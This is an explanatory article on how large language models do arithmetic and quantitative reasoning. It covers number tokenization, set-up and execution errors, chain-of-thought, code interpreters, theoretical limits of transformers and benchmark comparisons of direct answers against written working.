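# Quantitative reasoning in large language models: chain-of-thought, code execution and the limits of arithmetic

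## How language models handle numbers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Most such models have no built-in calculator. They learn to work with numbers during training, largely from text in which people calculate and reason, sometimes incorrectly. Quantitative reasoning is the multi-step part of this ability, in which the model works out from a description what to calculate and then calculates it.

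Language models' mathematical ability is uneven. In 2026 AI systems settled two of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced on September 8 that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, rather than an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in the Lean community blog's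 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Yet earlier the same year, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding pairs of random numbers. Most were already making errors at twenty digits.

The two findings don't contradict each other, because the conditions were so different. The systems behind the proofs were newer and worked at length, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Bie and colleagues' prompt ended "Write just the answer." The one model in their test that held up much better was a version of Gemini that could run code. Room to write out the work, the ability to run code and automatic proof checking may each account for some of the gap. They could matter because of how a network takes in and produces numbers.

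### Tokens and digits

A program called a tokenizer splits text into units called tokens before the network processes it. A common word is often a single token, while a long number is usually several. In each run, called a forward pass, the network replaces every token with a list of learned values, passes these through its layers, and produces one new token. The new token is added to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

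Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. GPT-3's tokenizer, from 2020, used byte pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that this method split numbers haphazardly, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. Developers later moved to regular schemes. The table shows how each scheme splits the number 1030996, combining Singh and Strouse's survey with later ones by Bie and colleagues and by Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026).

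| Scheme | 1030996 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair merges | no fixed pattern | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, OLMo (2024) |
| Single digits | 1 / 0 / 3 / 0 / 9 / 9 / 6 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma 3; Gemini 2.5, judging by its token counts |
| Threes, from the left | 103 / 099 / 6 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5; Claude Opus 4.1, judging by its token counts |

Llama 3.1 also splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module built into that model, points out that a token's value therefore depends on how many digits come after it. For example, 3847 is split into 384 and 7, so the token 384 stands for 3,840, while in 384712 the same token stands for 384,000. The network has to work out which value applies from the digits that follow.

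Addition is harder when numbers are split into three-digit tokens from the left. In Singh and Strouse's example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the inputs become 830/208/0 and 352/945/6, and the answer becomes 118/315/36. The answer has one more digit than the inputs, so its tokens don't line up with the input tokens that produce them. With commas, the same sum reads 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. No token in these vocabularies contains both a digit and a comma, so the commas force the digits to be grouped from the right, and 080, 456 and 536 line up. Single-digit tokens avoid the problem but make sequences longer, a trade-off that the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes.

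Dutulescu and colleagues stress that the list of values representing the token 154 is not built to mark it as one more than 153. The network learns that relation only from the contexts in which the two tokens appear in training text, and many numbers rarely appear there.

People who add on paper start at the right, where carries begin, but a model writes its answer from the left. A carry usually travels only a column or two, but a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, while 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A model that writes the answer directly has to work out these carries inside the network before it produces the first token. It cannot change a token later, though it can add a correction.

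### Set-up and execution

A wrong answer to a word problem can come about in two ways. Set-up is choosing the relevant quantities and the operations that connect them. Execution is carrying out those operations correctly. A person who computes a room's area when the question was about its perimeter has made a set-up error, however good the multiplication. Someone who writes 3 × 7 and gets 22 has made an execution error. (Both examples are from a list of error types in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025).)

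Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two skills separately. One of their problems asks how much Weng earns if she is paid $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They pose it in four forms. The ordinary form asks for the number, 10, and needs both skills. The second keeps the story but asks only for the expression, 12 × (50/60), which isolates set-up. The third replaces the numbers with letters, so the correct answer is x × (y/60) and there is nothing to calculate. The fourth drops the story and asks for the value of 12 × (50/60), which tests only execution. They call set-up "abstract formulation" and execution "arithmetic computation".

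Other researchers classify errors by reading the model's working. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) separates "formulation" errors, where the model translates the story into the wrong mathematics, from calculation errors and errors of logic. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) counts a misread percentage or a misread "double" as a set-up error, and 175 + 140 + 280 = 695 as an arithmetic error (the sum is 595). Classifying errors this way takes judgment. Some of the "wrong" answers in the Arabic study rested on a consistent reading of an ambiguous question, so the question may be at fault.

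The two skills also interact, since one sound set-up can leave far less to calculate than another.

### One problem, four ways

A warehouse receives 3,847 boxes of 268 pens each and returns a quarter of the pens. How many remain? The warehouse receives 1,030,996 pens and returns 257,749, so 773,247 remain.

**A direct answer** is the number and nothing else. If the tokenizer splits digits into groups of three and the model writes no comma, the answer is two tokens, 773 and 247. The network must have dealt with the multiplication, the quarter and the subtraction by the end of the pass that produces 773. Rounding to 4,000 × 200 gives 800,000, which is a reasonable estimate but gets the first token wrong. The typical risk is a number of the right size with a wrong digit somewhere inside, such as 773,947, and nothing on the page shows the mistake. A reader normally can't tell which kind of error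 produced a wrong answer either, though some wrong answers have a recognizable cause. An answer of 257,749 is the number of pens returned, so the model answered a different question. An answer of 773,180 is what remains if the warehouse sends back 962 whole boxes, a quarter of 3,847 rounded up, which is also a set-up error.

**A chain-of-thought** is working that the model writes out before its answer:

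```
3,847 × 200 = 769,400
3,847 × 60  = 230,820
3,847 × 8   =  30,776
769,400 + 230,820 + 30,776 = 1,030,996 pens arrive
1,030,996 ÷ 4 = 257,749 pens go back
1,030,996 − 257,749 = 773,247 pens remain
```

Splitting the work into lines leaves much less to compute in any one pass, and every intermediate result stays in the text, where later passes can use it. However, an error in one line carries into the lines that depend on it. If the second line came out as 230,720, the total would be 1,030,896, the quarter 257,724 and the answer 773,172. Each later step would be calculated correctly, the division would still come out even, and nothing would look wrong. The model can also drop a line, miscopy a number from one line to the next, or stop too early and report the number of pens returned instead of the final answer.

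**A program** hands the arithmetic over. The model writes code, and a code interpreter, a separate piece of software, runs it and returns the output:

```python
boxes = 3847
pens_per_box = 268
arrived = boxes * pens_per_box
returned = arrived // 4
print(arrived - returned)   # 773247
```

Python multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, so the calculation is safe as long as the interpreter actually does it. The set-up can still be wrong. If the last line had been `print(returned)`, the interpreter would have printed the wrong answer, 257749, without raising an error. The `//` operator poses a smaller risk of the same kind because it discards any remainder. This does no harm here, since 1,030,996 is divisible by four, but it would change the answer if there were a remainder.

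Models also make mistakes when they move between prose and code. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model alternates between written reasoning and code, and each new step can use the output of the previous one. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a failure in which the model miscalculates a value in prose and then types it into the program as a constant. A line such as `arrived = 1030896` is valid Python, so the interpreter cannot detect the mistake. Bie and colleagues found that the version of Gemini that could run code sometimes did not use the tool and sometimes miscopied the tool's output into its reply.

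In **self-verification**, a model checks its own answer, with or without a tool, and the value of the check depends on the method. Repeating the same steps can easily repeat the same mistake, so a different method is better. In the pens example, if a quarter of the pens go back, each box keeps 201 of its 268, and 3,847 × 201 is 769,400 + 3,847, or 773,247. (This method is also easier to carry out from the start, but a model that begins with 3,847 × 268 will miss it.) The second calculation would expose the error in the faulty chain above, which gave 773,172. Checking the last digit would also expose it, since 7 × 1 ends in 7, but an estimate of about 800,000 would not.

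Recalculating an answer doesn't help if the check repeats the same misreading of the question. A model that interpreted "a quarter of the pens" to mean whole boxes could confirm 773,180 every time it checked. Because the same network produces the answer and checks it, it can also accept a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. Hwang and colleagues describe a weakness in using code as a check, in which models finish the derivation in prose and run code only to confirm the result, so the code adds no new computation to the solution.

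### Models trained to reason

Any chat model will write out steps if the prompt asks for them. The prompt can include a few worked examples or just a phrase such as "let's think step by step"; *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) presents both techniques. Both change only the prompt, not the network.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1, have been trained further so that they routinely write out long working. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as optimising a model against rewards that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. In the simplest version, given by Hwang and colleagues, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

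Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pens problem during training, and two reach the correct answer, 773,247. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, scores each solution by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The two correct solutions score about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and the tokens of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight had been right, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, which is why Hwang and colleagues drop such problems partway through training.

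The reward does not depend on the working, so a solution with two errors that cancel out scores as well as one with none. The model also does not have to be shown how long to write or when to recheck a step. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way without first being fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, learned to write long chains and correct itself. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, explains that when a model is in use, the working often goes into separate "reasoning tokens", and a developer can choose how much effort the model spends. A reasoning model asked for just the answer may therefore write a good deal before the answer appears, so a short reply is not necessarily a direct answer in the sense used for the pens.

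### The benchmarks

A few tests recur in research on quantitative reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH contains problems from high-school competitions in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. MATH-500 is a 500-question subset that takes less compute to run. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-question competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Omni-MATH contains problems at the level of mathematical olympiads.

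AIME has two versions a year, so a full year's set has thirty questions, each worth more than three percentage points. Small differences between models on one year's AIME therefore mean little.

Researchers usually grade these tests by the final answer alone. Cheng and colleagues object that this doesn't separate errors in setting up a problem from errors in calculation, since a model that chooses the right operations but multiplies wrong scores zero, as does one that misreads the problem. The tests also require little heavy arithmetic. GSM8K mostly uses small numbers, and AIME problems reward finding an approach that keeps the numbers manageable. A model can score well on both and still be unreliable at 3,847 × 268, so measuring long multiplication requires a separate test.

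## What theory says about one-pass answers, written steps and tools

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each forward pass runs through them once, in order. In every layer, attention lets each position in the text gather information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then computes something from that information. A layer can use results only from the layers before it, so one pass can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. This limit stays the same when the problem gets longer.

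A fixed number of layers limits some calculations more than others. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only three rounds. Other calculations are harder to regroup, and theorists have tried to work out which calculations a network can do with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets.

Writing out steps lets a model run more layers in sequence than a single pass allows, because each pass that builds on a written result starts again from the first layer. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run up to 4,000 layers in sequence.

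### Expressions with many operations

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, turned this intuition into theorems about evaluating arithmetic expressions. To keep long numbers out of the way, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which every result wraps round to a small whole number and each number is a single token. Modulo 11, for example, 7 × 8 is 56, which leaves a remainder of 1. The chain-of-thought does one operation at a time and copies down the rest:

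```
(7 × 8 + 3) × 5 = (1 + 3) × 5 = 4 × 5 = 9
```

For direct answers, they proved that a fixed number of layers is not enough, even if the network's width grows as any polynomial in the length of the expression. At some length, every such network gets at least one expression wrong. They also proved that a network can get every expression right by writing out the steps above, using five layers, five attention heads in each, and a width that does not depend on the length of the expression.

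The negative result comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. The class NC1 allows only two-input gates, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a few more layers. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. A transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Feng and colleagues showed that evaluating expressions is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, so if a transformer could do it in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same.

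They also trained small transformers on a million examples per dataset. Models trained on data that included the steps needed only three layers for near-perfect accuracy on expressions with four to six operations. Models trained to answer directly did much worse, even with five layers. A model trained with steps on expressions of up to 15 operations still did well on expressions of 16 to 18.

The theorem is narrower than the claim that transformers can't do arithmetic without chain-of-thought. It doesn't give the length at which a particular network starts to fail, and a word problem with three operations may be far below that length. It also leaves out carries and place value, because it treats every number as one token. The written working it allows is long, with about 10,000 tokens for an expression with 100 operations and no brackets, because each line repeats everything not yet calculated.

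### How much working is enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. They built a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, at one machine step per written token. They also proved upper bounds on this power. The table gives the results for an input of n tokens.

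| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory |
| About n | Every task that a finite-state machine can do, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Such a machine can track the order of five cups through a long series of swaps using 120 states, one for each order. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer cannot do all tasks of this kind without written steps, but it can if it writes one step for each input, such as each swap.

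A logarithmic number of steps is only about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a reason. If the working is that short and uses a fixed set of symbols, the number of possible workings is only polynomial in the input length. For an input of length 1,000, thirty binary symbols allow about a billion workings, or 1,000³. A circuit can check them all at the same time and pick the valid one, so the problem was already in TC0 without the written steps.

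According to the bottom row of the table, written steps are enough, in principle, for any calculation with an efficient algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical. Their construction also assumes an idealised network, in which each attention head averages evenly over the tokens it selects, no position attends to itself, and the normalisation inside each layer is slightly more flexible than usual. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions.

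The separation between direct answers and written steps depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. Proving it is hard. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. Wide belief also seems less reliable than it did a year ago. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some search problems are. He also reported that both companies then proved a long-standing conjecture related to P ≠ NP. Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1. If the classes were equal, the proof that direct answers fail would no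 longer hold, but the small network that succeeds by writing its steps would still exist.

### Multiplication fits in a shallow circuit

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that addition and multiplication of whole numbers are both in TC0. A transformer with ordinary attention can in principle express both, so the theory does not rule out a direct answer to 3,847 × 268.

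Long multiplication is less sequential than the school method suggests. In a four-digit by three-digit multiplication, the twelve products of single digits don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them all at once. Grouped by column, from the ones upwards, they add up to 56, 74, 102, 80, 34 and 6 in our example. The carries can be handled after these sums. The ones digits of the six totals form one number, the tens digits, shifted one place left, form another, and the hundreds digits, shifted two places left, form a third. This leaves 640,246 + 380,750 + 10,000, which is 1,030,996. For longer numbers, another regrouping of this kind leaves just two numbers to add. A circuit can do that last addition in few sequential steps too, because a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and the circuit can test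 all the candidates at the same time.

Dividing by four and subtracting are also shallow, so the whole pens problem needs only a fixed number of shallow operations, and a large enough network could answer it in one pass. When a real model gets it wrong, the cause may be that training didn't find the right weights or that the network is too small, neither of which is a limit of transformers in general.

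Amiri and colleagues connect the difficulty of training to sensitivity, meaning how many single changes to the input would change the answer. The extreme case is parity, whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, because flipping any bit flips the answer. A transformer can represent parity, but only with very finely tuned weights, which training does not find on long inputs. Multiplication is also highly sensitive. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few tokens. In the team's experiments, a transformer learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits from a running tally, and still learned it when up to about two of every three entries were left out.

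A hard-attention transformer is a simplified kind of transformer in which each head reads only the token with the highest score. Amiri and colleagues proved, without assuming anything about TC0 and NC1, that this kind of network needs written working at least proportional to the length of the input for both parity and multiplication. In outline, fixing some of the input digits is enough to determine which tokens each head reads. If the working is short, many of the remaining digits can then change without affecting anything the network writes, so it cannot be right every time.

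Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, extended the result for multiplication from the worst case to random numbers and showed that a linear amount of written working is also enough. This settles the order of growth, but the constants are tiny, so the bound is no practical guide to how much a model should write for a four-digit multiplication. For one head in one layer, the explicit bound starts at numbers of about 2,500 decimal digits, where a network that writes only two scratch tokens gets the product right at most about one time in sixteen. The bound also doesn't apply to ordinary attention, which can combine information from every earlier token.

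### How errors add up

The results so far concern what a perfectly configured network could do. A real network makes mistakes, and a longer chain gives it more chances to make one. If each step fails independently with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, then an n-step chain gives the right answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
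|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Breaking a calculation into smaller steps helps only up to a point, because each step gets easier but there are more of them. Errors compounded in roughly this way in Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts that its pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain, which corresponds to an error rate of between a half and two-thirds per step.

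The formula covers only execution. If the model sets up the problem correctly with probability s, the chance of a right answer is roughly s(1 − p)ⁿ, and better calculation cannot raise it above s.

Yann LeCun and others have applied the same formula to single tokens to argue that long outputs are bound to go wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that tokens are not equally risky. In ordinary text, only about 9% of them depend strongly on distant context, and the rest are nearly safe. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text each have a 1% error rate and the rest are treated as safe, the chance of no error is 40%, against 0.004% if all 1,000 are equally risky. They present this model as a synthesis of existing findings and have not fitted it to data. The model also seems to describe written arithmetic poorly, because almost every digit matters and no other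 digit can replace it.

Their point that errors are correlated carries over better. If half of all problems produce no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but 100 steps succeed 57% of the time instead of 37%. An average error rate can therefore make long chains look less reliable than they are. Arbuzov and colleagues also take the gains from majority voting as evidence against the formula, which is less convincing. If 37% of solutions are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common one, so voting can help even if the formula is correct.

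Self-correction can slow the decline in accuracy over a long chain, or stop it. If the model catches 90% of its mistakes immediately and repairs them without making new ones, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. Accuracy still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. If the model can come back to a mistake at any later point, accuracy levels off instead of falling towards zero. For example, if a correct solution goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and a wrong one recovers with probability 10%, the chance of being right settles near 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, however long the chain gets.

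Early experiments give mixed evidence on whether models recover that often. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested, including those with no special training in self-correction, recovered at least some of the time from errors planted in its reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a "blind spot" in most models, which often leave errors in their own output uncorrected although they can correct errors in text from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted models to correct it.

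To recover from an error, a model also needs some sign that it made one. A model that only reads forward has no reason to go back after the slip in the faulty pens calculation, or after misreading a question. In both cases the chance of recovery is close to zero, so the original formula holds.

### Two theorems about tools

A code interpreter avoids the problem by doing the steps outside the network. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that this gives a model abilities it could not get from text alone. They started from an earlier argument that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more or less likely, so a solution with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. But a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny chance, so almost no solution has zero probability. Lin and Xu therefore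 count a solution as available only if its probability is above some threshold ε.

Their first theorem uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that gives each new input a completely random output and repeats that output whenever the input recurs. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's m-bit output for some input. A model connected to the oracle can look it up, but a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits. For a suitable ε, the solution is therefore available only with the tool.

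Lin and Xu's proof has a gap. It also requires every solution available to the text-only model to stay available to the model with the tool. They argue that this holds because the model with the tool could answer without calling it. That gives each text-only solution some probability, but a model that usually writes code may give it less than ε.

The larger problem with applying the theorem to arithmetic is that the oracle's output follows no rule, so reasoning can't produce it. The product 3,847 × 268 follows from the two numbers in the question, and a text-only model can work it out in writing. Even SHA-256, which Lin and Xu offer as a real approximation to a random oracle, is a published procedure that a model could carry out without tools, given enough steps. The theorem is a good description of tools that supply information the model doesn't have, such as a search engine or a private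 database, but a calculator supplies no new information.

Lin and Xu's second theorem, which is closer to practice, compares the number of tokens needed to carry out a method in words and in code. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens in Python, while a model that writes out every check in words needs at least ten million. For any token budget, there is some problem size at which the program fits but the written-out version does not.

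The comparison holds the method fixed, however, because Lin and Xu treat two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same core algorithm. The theorem therefore shows that a particular method is out of reach, but a model may still reach the answer by another. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time would exceed any realistic token budget, but with the formula n(n + 1)/2 a model gets 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The theorem matters most where no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't know one.

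Code execution also gives less of an advantage for a single long multiplication than for a loop. The token count includes the prompt, the program and the tool's output, so a program that multiplies two d-digit numbers needs tokens for about 2d digits of input and 2d of output. Its token count grows with d, whereas the loop's stayed almost constant. Written out in text, the school method takes d rows of about d digits each. For 20-digit numbers that is around 420 digits plus the additions, well within the 16,384 tokens per response that Lin and Xu allowed in their experiments. At 200 digits the rows alone take about 40,000 digits, which would not fit at one token per digit. Other methods need less space, and the working in Baliga and Kim's construction grows only linearly with d, as the program's token count does. The token limit is not what stops a text-only model on the sums most people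 ask about.

Errors are a better explanation of why tools help. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 products of single digits. If each goes wrong independently 0.1% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right is 67%, and at 1% it is under 2%, even before the products are added up. A program replaces those steps with ones that practically never fail. The model still has to copy about 80 digits into and out of the tool, which is easier than multiplying them but can also go wrong. Lin and Xu make this argument informally when they describe models "offloading" tedious calculations to avoid slips, though neither theorem includes an error rate. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide supporting evidence in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, where code helped the models they tested when Python ran it, but not when the model had to trace the program itself.

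## Chain-of-thought compared with direct answers

Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought by giving a model the same questions with two prompts, one that gets it to write out its steps and one that asks for the answer alone, and taking the difference in accuracy. The gain varies a great deal with the kind of question and the model, and also with how the researchers obtain the direct answer.

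### Eight worked examples, or one sentence

Chain-of-thought became a standard technique after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved word problems in front of each test question and compared two versions of this prompt, keeping everything else the same. In one of the problems, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The first version of the prompt gave only the answer, 11. The second added a sentence or two of working: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

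The largest model they tested was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a network does). *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with the answer-only examples and 56.9% with the worked ones. The higher score was slightly better than the 55% scored by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

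Wei and colleagues also tested three other prompts to find out why the steps helped. In the first, the examples showed only an equation before the answer, which helped on problems with one or two steps but did little for GSM8K. In the second, the examples showed a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave the model extra forward passes. In the third, the steps came after the answer. Accuracy with the second and third prompts was about the same as with direct answers. This fits the theory that steps help because later passes can read the intermediate results, since dots store no results and steps after the answer come too late to use.

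Written steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models often set problems up wrongly. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another large Google model, they judged 46% to be nearly right, with a calculation slip, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

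Kojima and colleagues then showed that a model could do much of this without any examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then returned this working to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in its reply. For the direct answer, they put a similar cue straight after the question. The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. MultiArith is an easier set of word problems.

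| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 48.7% | 93.0% |

On GSM8K, the one sentence accounts for 30 of the 38 points between the top and bottom rows. The model could evidently already write useful intermediate steps, and the prompt mainly got it to do so. PaLM improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%, and reached 70.1% with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from many attempts. On problems that need only one step, the sentence made little difference, raising accuracy from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set and lowering it from 72.2% to 69.6% on another.

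### Where written steps help

By 2024, researchers were using chain-of-thought for all kinds of tasks, including many with no calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year to find out where it helped. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on the same model and test, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking a series of coin flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain-of-thought.

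They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. With chain-of-thought, average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic tasks, and from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. The next table shows some of their mathematics results, with the direct answer first and chain-of-thought second. GSM8K-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones.

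| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% → 29.6% | 1.8% → 6.7% | 4.0% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% → 85.4% | 6.0% → 34.4% | 13.8% → 47.2% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.1% → 94.6% | 13.7% → 54.8% | 23.8% → 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% → 95.8% | 26.0% → 60.3% | 35.2% → 73.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2% → 96.1% | 32.3% → 50.8% | 34.6% → 63.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 67 points on GSM8K from chain-of-thought, though it is far smaller than the models in which Wei and colleagues saw any benefit. The size threshold they found was specific to the models of 2022. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now use a great deal of chain-of-thought in training, which probably explains most of the change. The older Llama 2 7B gained 23 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH, where the individual steps were apparently too hard for it.

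The best models gained less from chain-of-thought on GSM8K than Llama 3.1 8B did, but this doesn't mean that written steps were less useful to them. Their accuracy with steps was already about 96%, so the gain could only shrink as their direct answers improved. Scores have barely risen since, and in 2026 several much larger models reached about 97% with chain-of-thought. The remaining errors may be due as much to ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys as to the models.

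Chain-of-thought also helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. For some models, questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for at least 95% of the total gain. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, they accounted for 1.8 of the 1.9 points gained.

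That figure is the highest in a wide range. Across the 14 models, the median share of the gain that came from questions involving an equals sign was about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU Pro. For Llama 2 7B, it was only a tenth on MMLU. But only about one MMLU question in ten involved an equals sign, so even 62% is a disproportionate share. Because the test depends partly on the model's own reply, it shows what kind of working helped but can't always be used to predict which questions will benefit.

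### Set-up or execution

A written solution could help a model set up a problem, carry out the calculation, or both. Sprague and colleagues tried to separate these two stages, which they called planning and execution. For the planning stage, they had a model write a Python program that expressed the solution to a GSM8K problem. In one condition the model then gave the answer straight away, and in another it worked through its program step by step in text. Every prompt in this test included worked examples, so the scores differ slightly from those in the previous table.

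| Model | Direct answer | Program, then direct answer | Program, then written working | Ordinary chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 10.6% | 45.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 19.6% | 78.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 39.3% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

Giving the model a program changed accuracy by between −2 and +7 points, while letting it work through the program in writing added between 34 and 59 points. Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.4% when Python ran programs of this kind, so the programs were mostly sound. Sprague and colleagues concluded that writing out the steps mainly helps with execution.

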